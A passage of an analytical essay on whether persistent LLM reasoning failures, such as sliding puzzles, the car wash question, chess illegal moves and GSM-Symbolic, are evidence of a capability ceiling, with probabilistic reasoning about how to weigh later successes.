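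The remaining input is 0.95, the probability that the error survives if there is a ceiling. A critic might argue for a much lower number, since a company can train a model to avoid a known error without fixing the underlying weakness. This is the most interesting of the three disputes because it determines how strongly later successes count as evidence against a ceiling.

### Sotala's argument from surprising failures

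Kaj Sotala's essay, mentioned in Section 1, is the most careful attempt to argue from model failures while conceding that they will go away.

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) collects simple tasks that early 2025 models got wrong.

The first is a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. Sotala asked for the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had double-checked its answer several times, but pieces vanished from the board and reappeared in its solution. Four other models moved a piece diagonally, which the rules forbid. One of them, GPT-4.5, called its 30-move solution minimal, though 15 moves are enough. But when Sotala began by asking Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program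 that found the 15-move solution.

Another failure came from coaching, where Sotala told models to ask the user exactly one question at a time, but Claude and every version of GPT up to GPT-4o kept asking several. He also quotes someone who repeatedly beat the reasoning model o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same trick in the same chat. In the last game, o1 conceded when it was one move from winning.

Sotala's argument assumes that these failures are surprising, because anyone who had seen what else the models can do would expect them to succeed. Some readers doubted this. One solved the sliding puzzle in plain text, without drawing or copying anything, and kept having to write "oops". Another suggested that the puzzle mostly tests a feel for two-dimensional space, which people get from living in the world. Sotala replied to a similar objection that the errors seemed to him to be at the core of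 how LLMs reason, but admitted that this was a strong intuition and not a rigorous argument.

Next, he says he is "certain" that a little training on any of these tasks would fix the failure, so he accepts that an LLM could learn to solve a sliding puzzle. He infers that the models' existing training, which must have included many similar tasks, failed to generalise to tasks that differ from those in training. He thinks LLMs apply a stock pattern without checking whether it fits. For example, coaches in the training text often ask several questions at once, so the model does too, whatever its instructions are. Ruthenis had put a similar idea more starkly in *A Bear Case*, where he described what LLMs can do as a set of separate points, each with a small neighbourhood around it.

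The last step is that a system that generalises this badly won't become a general intelligence without new breakthroughs, because a general intelligence has to cope with novelty by definition. This step is weaker than it looks. One commenter pointed out that people also generalise badly, and that students who have learned to solve a puzzle often fail to recognise it when a psychologist changes the names and appearances. Another said that it is very hard to tell a system that can't generalise from one that generalises unreliably and is getting better. Sotala's own experience at least partly fits the second description, since he writes that newer models make fewer of these errors.

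### Can a later success be "zero evidence"?

Sotala adds that if future models succeed at everything on his list, this will be "zero evidence" that they can reach AGI. That at first appears to break a basic rule of probability, because if a failure raises someone's belief in a limit, a success on the same test has to lower it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* with the story of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If a woman fled after someone denounced her, this proved her guilt. If she stayed, the devil had detained her. Her accusers counted both outcomes as evidence of guilt, which can't be right. The probability of a hypothesis H is the sum of two parts, one in which the evidence E turns up and one in which it doesn't:

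P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

Today's belief is therefore a weighted average of the two beliefs someone might hold after the test. If one is higher than today's, the other has to be lower.

An error that persists and one that disappears needn't change the probability of a ceiling by the same amount. LessWrong's entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* says that a high probability of weak evidence in one direction has to balance a low probability of strong evidence in the other. In the worked example, the error has a 0.775 chance of surviving the next generation, which would raise the probability of a ceiling by about 0.07, and a 0.225 chance of disappearing, which would lower it by about 0.23. Multiplied by their chances, the two changes are the same size, apart from rounding.

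Sotala can answer the objection because he is describing two different tests. In the first, a model attempts a puzzle that nobody has specifically trained it on. He has to accept that a pass would have counted against his view. In the second, a later model attempts the same puzzle after its developers have had a chance to read his essay. They might have applied a targeted fix, which means training on a failed task or close copies of it to remove the failure. A pass is then quite likely whether or not LLMs generalise well, so it is poor evidence either way.

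In the worked example, suppose that developers fix half of the published errors that would otherwise have survived, and that they can do this equally well with or without a ceiling. A disappearance then has a probability of 0.525 with a ceiling and 0.65 without one, so it lowers the probability of a ceiling from 0.3 to 0.26. Without these fixes, it would lower it to 0.07. Fewer errors survive, but each survival still has a likelihood ratio of 1.36 because the fixes remove the same share of survivals under both hypotheses. It is therefore consistent to count failures as evidence while giving very little weight to later successes on the same published tasks.

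Giving repeated failures no weight as evidence for a ceiling is consistent only if a fix is certain. Sotala himself says only that the companies "might" fix these failures, so "zero" is an exaggeration, though perhaps a small one.

In the comments, Sotala distinguishes his position from what he calls a Marcus-type prediction, for example that LLMs will never solve the sliding puzzle. A company can refute that by training on sliding puzzles. Sotala expects instead that LLMs will master any such task but go on showing puzzling deficiencies in other important tasks that nobody trained them on. This is much harder to refute, but also much harder to confirm. Any imperfect system will have some puzzling deficiency, so finding another one is almost certain with or without a ceiling, and the likelihood ratio of that finding is about 1. To get real evidence, someone would have to measure how common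 such deficiencies are and whether they are becoming rarer, which a collection of anecdotes can't show.

### What would change Sotala's mind

Sotala said he would be more willing to believe that LLMs could reach AGI if scaling went back to improving generalisation at the rate it once had. If a bigger model handles unfamiliar tasks better without being trained on them, the improvement did not come from a targeted fix. GPT-4.5's disappointing results were his main reason for thinking that this had stopped happening. A commenter replied that he had not yet seen any numerical estimate showing that capabilities were growing more slowly for each increase in computing power. Sotala accepted that he had no theoretical reason to expect the slowdown to last.

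Sotala was less sure about reasoning models. He first put a 70% chance on their not changing the overall picture, since a longer chain of reasoning also gives a model more chances to make errors it can't catch. One commenter then compared the failures to optical illusions, which a careful person can learn to work around, and suggested that long training in reasoning might teach models to do the same. Sotala considered how this could work. He realised that a model could learn to check whether anything it had written was strange or contradicted something earlier, and that this habit might catch most of the errors on his list. He cut his confidence to "something like 30% at most" and edited the essay because of this argument, without waiting for a new test result.

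Commenters soon reported that o4-mini-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI released within days of the essay, found the 15-move solution, as did the older o1. OpenAI can't have trained either model on the essay, so these successes are informative by Sotala's own standard. Both models apparently wrote a search program to find the solution. Sotala had said that anything that gives the right result counts as a success, and he had complained that models knew about such methods but didn't think to use them. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right search but didn't carry it out, and gave an answer of 23 moves.

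Other reports were just as mixed. When GPT-5 came out, the ordinary version still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way, while the reasoning version blocked the trick and won. A commenter asked Claude Opus 4 to check whether a coach's messages stayed within a ten-sentence limit, and it repeatedly flagged messages of fewer than ten sentences as breaking the rule. As Sotala's view predicts, a new error appeared that was similar to an old one. But most of these reports describe one person's chat with one model, so they can't establish a failure rate.

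In April 2026, Sotala explained in a post on *Kaj's shortform feed* why he found *AI 2027* unconvincing. He wrote that LLMs were still getting better at what developers explicitly train them to do, but still broke fairly easily on anything sufficiently unfamiliar. In his view, developers were adding more and more training data, which made more everyday tasks familiar, without making any progress on the fundamental limits. He described this as basically the same view as in the essay. It is firmer than "30% at most" would suggest, so he had presumably become less impressed by reasoning models in the meantime.

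Most of the big mathematical results of 2026 came after that post. In the essay, Sotala had expected LLMs to get ever better scores in mathematics and programming while producing little in the way of novel results "or generalizing outside those domains". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude's help in November 2026 is a novel result, but in a verifiable domain, where Sotala expected the most progress. It refutes his prediction if he meant novel results in any domain, but not if he meant only those outside mathematics and programming, and his sentence can be read either way.

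Sotala doesn't dismiss every success. Elsewhere in the feed, he recalls guessing about ten years earlier that abstract mathematics would take AI a particularly long time, and says this prediction has been proved wrong. He also counted continuing progress in programming and mathematics as evidence for the current paradigm.

### Chollet and the hand-filled holes

Sotala says that companies could patch the failures people point out. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, thinks that this is largely what they have been doing. According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he argued in a 2024 talk that apparent progress in some of LLMs' weak areas comes from superficial, brittle fixes by human annotators, who write training examples. Such work takes a lot of labour and doesn't scale. It also adds nothing to what he regards as intelligence, which he described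 on the Dwarkesh Podcast as the ability to learn efficiently and adapt to things one has never seen before.

ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* compares today's hand-made examples with the hand-written rules of symbolic AI. Researchers used to write hundreds of patterns, and now they collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. A few patterns make up most of the language people use, so almost any sample covers the common cases, but the rare ones form a very long tail. Nobody knows which rare patterns the examples have covered, so developers can only wait for errors and fix them one at a time, which the post calls "whack-a-specific-mole". Mind Matters' *Verify, Then Trust* (2025) likewise lists LLM bloopers that it says people later patched.

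This is good evidence that targeted fixes happen and can leave gaps, but much weaker evidence that they account for most of the improvement. Companies rarely publish their training data, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a particular error disappeared because of a targeted fix or because the next model was better in general. Chollet's claim about human labour is also partly out of date, because reinforcement learning removes much of the need for hand-written examples in domains where answers can be checked.

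One commenter on Sotala's essay suggested that an AI might become good at finding its own weak areas and building the training data to fix them. Sotala writes in his feed that LLMs are general in the sense that developers can train them to do an immense range of tasks, but not in the sense that they can learn widely while in use. If targeted fixes became easy and automatic, the first kind of generality might be enough for most practical purposes. It would still be a poor guide to how a model handles a task that neither a person nor an AI had thought to train it on.

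A targeted fix can also produce some generalisation, so it matters how far its benefits spread. In a 2024 study quoted by Sotala, Xie and colleagues gave LLMs extra training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying and who is telling the truth. The models became almost perfect on the training puzzles but struggled with slight variations. Even so, the training consistently improved their ability to generalise.

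### How to tell a fix from generalisation

The simplest method is to keep some of the test secret. Suppose a critic writes 100 puzzles of the same type and publishes only 50, and a current model solves 10% of each set. If the next model solves 90% of the published puzzles and 15% of the secret ones, its developers have probably trained it on the published puzzles or close copies. If it solves 90% and 85%, it has learned something that applies to new puzzles of that type. A critic who has already published everything can still write new variants after the new model comes out. The commenter who rephrased a couple of Marcus's old prompts for GPT-4 did this on a very small scale.

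A model that passes the secret puzzles may still have been trained specifically on sliding puzzles. A developer could train it on a million random ones, and it would then probably solve any new board. To detect this, the variants have to differ in more than their details, and Sotala's list suggests a way to do that. He thinks the vanishing puzzle pieces may have the same cause as an error in a story he was writing with Claude, in which a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in its pocket and later touched the object as if she were still wearing the jacket. If a model improved at sliding puzzles and also stopped losing track of objects in stories, practice on sliding puzzles would be a less likely explanation. If it improved only at the puzzles, Sotala's view would look more plausible.

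Some people already keep private tests. Sotala quotes someone who had written ten logic puzzles about two years earlier and planned to "freak out" if LLMs solved them. DeepSeek's model got two right and o3-mini-high got three. A one-puzzle difference out of ten is too small to mean anything, and nobody else can check whether the puzzles are fair. But if a later model solved nine or ten, that would be hard to explain as a targeted fix, as long as the puzzles hadn't leaked.

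The deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as new to a model that has been trained on a large share of everything people have written. The commenter who wrote *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* said he had found no principled way to decide this. His project tried to avoid the problem by generating systems at random and asking models to work out their rules by experiment. Since the systems didn't exist before the test, the right answers could hardly be in the training data. A model could still have practised on similar tasks, so a success would be strong evidence that it generalises within that kind of task and weaker evidence that it generalises to less similar ones.

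## When are two errors, years apart, the same failure?

Whether a failure has persisted often depends on how someone describes it. Someone has to choose a failure type, meaning the description under which two separate errors count as the same, and critics tend to choose broader types than proponents do. The worked example in Section 3 left out this choice. It followed "a certain error" through three generations on the assumption that anyone could recognise the error when it recurred.

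### Four levels of description

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four said walk, although he needed to take the car with him (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). If a model released in 2028 makes a similar mistake, people could call it the same failure at any of four levels. The table applies these levels to the car wash question and to chess, where LLMs have long made illegal moves.

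| What the two errors share | Car wash | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A wrong answer to the original question | An illegal move in one particular position |
| The task | Advice to leave behind something that has to be at the destination | Illegal moves in any position |
| The cause inside the model | A striking detail, such as a short distance, outweighs an unstated requirement | The model loses track of the pieces |
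| A broad label | "Brittle", "no common sense" | "Unreliable", "no model of the world" |

Models tend to stop failing on an exact prompt within a generation or two, as happened with most of the prompts that broke GPT-2, but the failure can return. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026) found that GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly in seven of ten tries, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got it wrong every time. Machines Do It Better's *Same Questions. New Models. Mixed Results* (2026) found a similar decline in letter counting from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Wunderlich left every setting at the provider's default, so the newer versions may have done worse on the car wash question because they reasoned less before answering.

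A broad label has the opposite problem, because it fits any imperfect system. Someone who called LLMs brittle in 2020 and says the same today is right both times, and would be even if the models now made a thousandth as many errors. By that standard people are brittle too, since 28.5% chose to walk when Wunderlich had the car wash question put to 10,000 of them.

The two middle levels are more informative. A critic can write new questions for the same task, so a company can't remove the failure by training on one sentence. The cause matters most to the ceiling argument but is the hardest to establish. Errors that look alike can have different causes, and Sotala suspected that two errors that look unrelated, his vanishing puzzle pieces and the jacket left in the closet, shared a cause.

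### What a fair failure type needs

For a fair comparison, the type of failure has to be defined before the new models come out. Otherwise, when a model succeeds, a critic can widen the type from the car wash prompt to common sense in general. When a model fails, a proponent can narrow the type to the original prompt, which now works. Alexander's bet on image generators met this requirement, but it covered only five prompts, so the result left much about compositionality open to dispute.

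A type of failure also needs a stated cause, so that readers can predict which other tasks a model should get wrong and which it shouldn't. If a model recommends walking to the car wash because the distance is short, the error should go away as the distance grows and reappear in other questions about short trips that require a car. Without a stated cause, errors about car washes, chess and arithmetic can be listed together but not shown to be the same type.

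Finally, comparing the two errors requires knowing how often each occurs. Suppose the error rate on a fixed type of task falls from 60% to 20%, then to 5% and then to 1% over four generations of models. A critic can truthfully say that the failure persists despite the extra data and computing power, and a proponent can truthfully say that it is sixty times rarer. Someone who tries ten independent prompts on each model will almost certainly see an error in the first generation, and has an 89% chance of seeing one in the second, 40% in the third and 10% in the fourth. With 300 prompts, the chance in the fourth is 95%. We therefore can't tell much from an example about how common an error is unless we also know how many prompts somebody tried.

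This matters even more for rare errors. If a model errs on one prompt in a thousand, someone who tries 3,000 independent prompts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The users of a popular chatbot try far more prompts than that every day, and they share the funniest results. Viral blunders and the hardest tasks a model has solved show the two extremes of its performance.

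If a model makes no errors on 3,000 independent prompts, its true error rate is probably below one in a thousand. A few dozen successes are too few to show that. Rare errors can still be harmful, especially in long tasks. An agent that averages one uncorrected error per thousand steps has only about a 37% chance of completing a thousand-step job without any.

### Song's three kinds of failure

The Caltech and Stanford review that Marcus cites, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), gives the most systematic classification so far. It divides failures into three kinds:

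- Fundamental failures usually come from the architecture (the basic design of the network) or the way developers train it, and affect many different tasks. One example is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't work out that B is A.
- Application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain where people would expect a model to do better, such as working out what somebody else believes.
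- Robustness issues are cases where a model seems to do a task well, but goes wrong when someone changes an unimportant detail, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

A single failure can have more than one label. Song and colleagues describe cognitive biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first, as fundamental failures that also show up as robustness issues. Both labels can apply because "fundamental" refers to the cause of the error and "robustness" to how it appears. Because of this overlap, the three labels can't be used as three separate counts.

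The review notes that significant failures persist even in simple scenarios, but it doesn't measure persistence. It collects studies of different models from different years, and nobody reran one fixed set of tests on each generation. Song and colleagues list this as future work, and propose regularly updated benchmarks that keep the old difficult cases and allow "longitudinal tracking of failure persistence". They do compare generations in a few places, reporting for example that GPT-3 largely failed standard tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of them but still fail easily when the tests are changed slightly. Someone could describe that as a failure that has mostly gone or as one that has persisted.

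A failure the review calls "fundamental" may not be permanent. The review cites evidence that the reversal curse affects GPT-style models but not BERT, an older language model with a different training method, and it lists ways to reduce the problem by adding reversed facts to the training data. Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* presented the review as evidence that architecture may limit how intelligent current systems can get. Song was more careful, telling the magazine that scaling alone is "unlikely to resolve all reasoning failures", which would be true even if scaling left only one unresolved.

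### The car wash question

Wunderlich, who works with the software company Opper, asked 53 models the car wash question. Eleven got it right on the first try, but when he asked each model ten times, only five were right every time and 33 were never right. Some right answers were luck. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving on the first try, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing food uses energy. It made the same argument ten more times and chose walking each time. Even ten tries are a small sample, since a model that errs one time in ten still has a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

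Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the five reliable models. All the earlier Claude models in the test had scored zero out of ten, so the failure had disappeared for this prompt. Two research groups then defined broader types of failure based on the question and got very different results for the same model.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 everyday choices in which an unstated requirement rules out the tempting option. Opus 4.6 chose correctly practically every time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as stated, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water, with added numbers that invite a calculation. Opus 4.6 spotted the problem and declined in only 44.5% of cases. Whether the failure has been solved therefore depends on which paper's description is used, since under the second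 it still occurs more than half the time.

The type of error Wu and colleagues study is arguably too different from the original, because the car wash question has a sensible answer, while the right response to their requests is to refuse. They also kept the requests that a strong model had gotten wrong, so, as they acknowledge, their rates don't show how often people encounter such errors in everyday use. The rates are more useful for comparing versions. Claude improved from 44.5% to 54.8% between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and GPT improved from 41.2% to 45.5% between 5.4 and 5.5, though GPT's smaller gain could be partly due to chance. At least for Claude, the failure became noticeably rarer but persisted.

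Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the original error belongs to a real category and wasn't just caused by the wording of the car wash question. In a larger set of questions, errors clustered where something had to be at the destination. The 14 models tested were right 61.5% of the time on those questions, compared with 82% to 93% for other hidden requirements, such as the shop having to offer the service. In their 100-choice test, the average model said to drive only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

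They also checked whether right answers came from detecting the requirement. Each of the 100 choices had a second version with one small change that removed the requirement, such as replacing a couch with a lamp that a person could carry. A model that always picks the cautious option gets the first version right and the second wrong. All ten models made more errors on the second version than on the first. They got the second version wrong in 12% to 39% of attempts, compared with 10% for human raters. Opus 4.6 got it wrong 18% of the time, so its perfect score on the first version somewhat overstated its ability to detect the requirement.

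To investigate the cause, Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment on seven models whose internal probabilities they could read, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would prefer driving equally strongly at any distance. But the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car only shifted the whole curve towards driving. Six of the models switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but largely because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. The error was gone from that model, but its likely cause was still there. This makes proponents' counts of disappeared errors as questionable as critics' counts of anecdotes.

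The models may still have the relevant knowledge. Wu and colleagues found that models could usually state the fact they had ignored once the misleading request was gone. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 tries with a short instruction on how to reason, but in none of 20 when the same instruction was part of a much longer prompt. The model can therefore work out the answer, but a critic would have a good case for saying that nobody can depend on it to do so.

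### Four versions, one sentence

The strongest apparent example of an error persisting across versions is probably a single error. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks tried the question on ChatGPT on 3 May 2026, selecting each of GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 with "thinking", the option to reason before answering, turned off. All four gave the same wrong answer word for word, ending "At that distance, walking is the clear winner." An LLM usually words its answer differently when asked the same question twice, so four separately trained models would be very unlikely to agree on every word.

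OpenAI's announcements suggest that, with thinking disabled, ChatGPT was probably using GPT-5.3 Instant whether Horrocks selected 5.3, 5.4 or 5.5. *Introducing GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Pro* (2026) presented a quick model numbered 5.3 and two slower ones numbered 5.4, but no quick 5.4. The next quick model, introduced in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), replaced GPT-5.3 Instant on 5 May, two days after Horrocks's test. This doesn't explain the GPT-5.2 result, but Horrocks also concluded that all four shared one response path. For the ceiling argument, the four results should count as one inherited error, with the same discount as the dependent survivals in Section 3.

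With thinking enabled, every version except 5.4 answered correctly. Horrocks also saw results change in both directions for other models. DeepSeek's R1 failed in late April and passed on 3 May, while a new Mistral model was wrong in all three of its modes, though the previous one had been right in two. His companion page, *The Carwash Test*, fixes the wording and scoring rules, which makes it hard to change the criteria later. But he usually tried each setting only once per round, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

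### Illegal moves in chess

A program can check whether a chess move is legal, so nobody has to judge the answers. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave several models the same 1,000 puzzles. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed an illegal move in 68.3% of them, GPT-4 in 18.3%, GPT-4 Turbo in 16.3% and GPT-4o in 12.7%. A critic could have found an illegal move from any of these models within minutes, but GPT-4o made the error less than a fifth as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

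*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models in whole games against an opponent that moves at random. The models could ask for the position and a list of legal moves. According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, most models in 2024 lost by breaking the rules or failed to win within the 200-move limit, whereas the reasoning models of 2025 "nailed" both the rules and the play. *Can LLMs Play Chess?* (Saplin, September 2025) reported that GPT-5 could beat an average player on chess.com.

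More recent figures look worse. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, a blog post by Jonathan (2026), reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model on the ChessBench site in July 2026, had an Elo rating of 1149, roughly that of a casual player. Up to 8.5% of its games ended in an illegal move, and for weaker models the share may be as high as a third. The post concludes that LLMs don't keep track of the board, and points out that competent people almost never make illegal moves.

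How similar the two failures look depends largely on whether one counts games or moves. Suppose a model makes 40 moves per game and each is equally likely to be illegal. A model that loses 8.5% of its games to illegal moves then makes one about every 450 moves. If GPT-4's rate of 18.3% per puzzle applied to each move, only about one game in 3,000 would get through 40 moves without an illegal one. Puzzles and full games are different tests, so this comparison doesn't measure improvement. Still, "LLMs make illegal moves" is true at both rates, though a model could finish most of its games only at the lower one.

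The cause is also less certain than the post suggests. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This suggests that working out the legal moves is a large part of the problem. But the model still made illegal moves 27% of the time when it had the list, and losing track of the pieces can't easily explain that. Claude also wrote the post's summary after Jonathan had argued it out of its first objections, so its agreement adds nothing to the evidence. A better test would be to have each model write down the position of every piece before it moves. This would distinguish illegal moves made after recording the positions correctly from those made after getting them wrong.

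## Is the fault in the model or in the test?

A model can fail a test because it lacks an ability or because the test is flawed, but only a missing ability is evidence for a ceiling. Two studies from Apple reported that leading models failed at school arithmetic and simple puzzles. Other researchers have since found serious faults in both studies, but these faults don't explain every failure. Models also failed the "Alice in Wonderland" problems, which were designed to rule out such faults. Those failures are harder to dismiss, but all the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier.

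### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A good driver who fails a driving test out of nerves has the competence, while a student who has memorised last year's answers can pass an exam without it. Both happen with LLMs. In the car wash studies in Section 4, once the misleading request was removed, models could usually state the fact they had ignored. Perplexity's Sonar, on the other hand, once gave the right answer for a silly reason.

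The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that when a machine and a person behave differently, the test conditions may be the cause, and that a fair comparison puts both under similar constraints. For example, image classifiers, which have to choose a label from a fixed list, sometimes label a meaningless pattern as an everyday object. When experimenters made people choose from a list too, people often picked the same label as the machine.

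The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, describe two ways to judge LLMs unfairly. One is to assume that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental may have caused it. The other is to dismiss a success because the model did the task differently than a person would.

Faulty tests are a particular problem for the argument from repeated failure because they produce the most persistent failures. No model can solve an unsolvable puzzle, so the failure recurs in every generation whether or not there is a ceiling, and the likelihood ratio of each recurrence is exactly 1. In the worked example in Section 3, three survivals raised the probability of a ceiling from 0.3 to 0.52. If there is a one in five chance that the test is faulty in a way that makes every model fail, the same three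 survivals raise it only to 0.44, and if the chance is one in two, only to 0.37.

### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them, but the problems are public, so the models may have trained on them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) tested how much of the score was real ability. It turned 100 of the problems into templates with changeable names and numbers but the same solution steps, then tested 25 models on 50 versions of each problem.

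They also made some questions harder by adding conditions that change the answer, such as a further price cut 25 minutes into a phone call. To others they added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

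The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

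Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs imitate the reasoning steps in their training data rather than reason logically. They also showed models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, which should have made it obvious that the clause didn't matter. This barely helped several of the models, though it helped some weaker ones a lot. GPT-4o did as well on problems with new names and numbers as on the originals, so the evidence against the strongest models comes mostly from the irrelevant clauses.

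In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined the effect of the new names and numbers. A model that can't solve a problem will probably fail most of its fifty versions too, so the versions can't be treated as independent questions. They therefore used a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that lets each problem have its own difficulty. Of the 20 open models they re-ran, only eight did significantly worse on the new versions, meaning that a drop that large would occur by chance less than one time in twenty. Running 20 such tests can be expected to produce about one false alarm, and after they corrected for this, only Microsoft's small model phi-2 still did significantly worse.

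Phi-2's score fell from 60% to 39.7%, but the drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues asked it to write a short program for each problem and had a computer run it. The templates had produced somewhat larger numbers than the original problems contained, though Mirzadeh and colleagues had thought the difference too small to matter. After allowing for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. A model that gets long sums wrong has a real weakness, but it may still be able to work out how to solve the problem.

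Some real drop still seems likely. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the new versions, and the average fall across all 20 was about five percentage points. These aren't 20 independent results, because every model answered versions of the same 100 problems. Memorisation of the original problems could explain part of the drop, and so could the larger numbers in the new versions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already faced a similar objection from Ivanova and colleagues. In a revised version of their paper, they accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a pupil who understands a problem should solve it whatever the people in it are called, so a true reasoner's results should show almost no variation. LLMs' results vary noticeably even when only the names change. This is a good argument that the models were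 unreliable, but a weaker one that they weren't reasoning, because a system can reason and still make mistakes.

Długosz and colleagues tested only models with at most 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and left out the irrelevant clauses. A replication in March 2026 tested such clauses on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write one for each of 1,000 questions, and 945 were usable. With all 945 included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

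The replicators then used GPT-5.5 to judge whether a sensible reader might take each clause into account. Only 117 of the 945 passed as irrelevant. In one rejected clause, a later review had turned three of a basketball player's three-pointers into two-pointers, which plausibly changes his score. In one that passed, some of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. On the 117 remaining questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

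The GPT-4o result is the most informative because that model was in the original study. Its drop disappeared even though the model had not improved, so the ambiguity of the clauses probably caused most of the drop. People usually assume that everything in a word problem is there for a reason, and a model that does the same isn't necessarily failing to reason.

The replication could be partly circular, however. An LLM did the filtering, so it may have kept the clauses that LLMs easily ignore. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, three times as many as GPT-5.5. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were close to zero whichever model did the filtering, which makes circularity less of a worry, but human judges would have been better. With only 117 questions, a real drop of two or three points could easily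 go unnoticed.

Nobody outside Apple can tell how many of the original clauses were ambiguous, and the few published examples are mixed. One question asks what Liam should pay now for his school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. O1-preview wrongly took 10% off the current prices. Another asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to donate some of each, and a careful person might wonder whether to leave out the donated ones. GPT-4o's 32-point drop is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't reason, although models did make some genuine errors of this kind in 2024.

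### The Illusion of Thinking

Several of the same researchers turned to reasoning models the following year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
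- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to change places. With *n* of each colour, this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues gave each model 25 attempts at every size of puzzle. Ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began writing shorter chains of reasoning, although most were well below their length limit. The researchers thought current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers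 to generalizable reasoning".

Alex Lawsen replied to the Apple paper within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the reply contained errors of its own, but two of its objections led to changes in the Apple paper. The clearer one was that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, so the models had scored zero for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues now report River Crossing results only for fewer than six pairs. They argue that the change hardly matters, since most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

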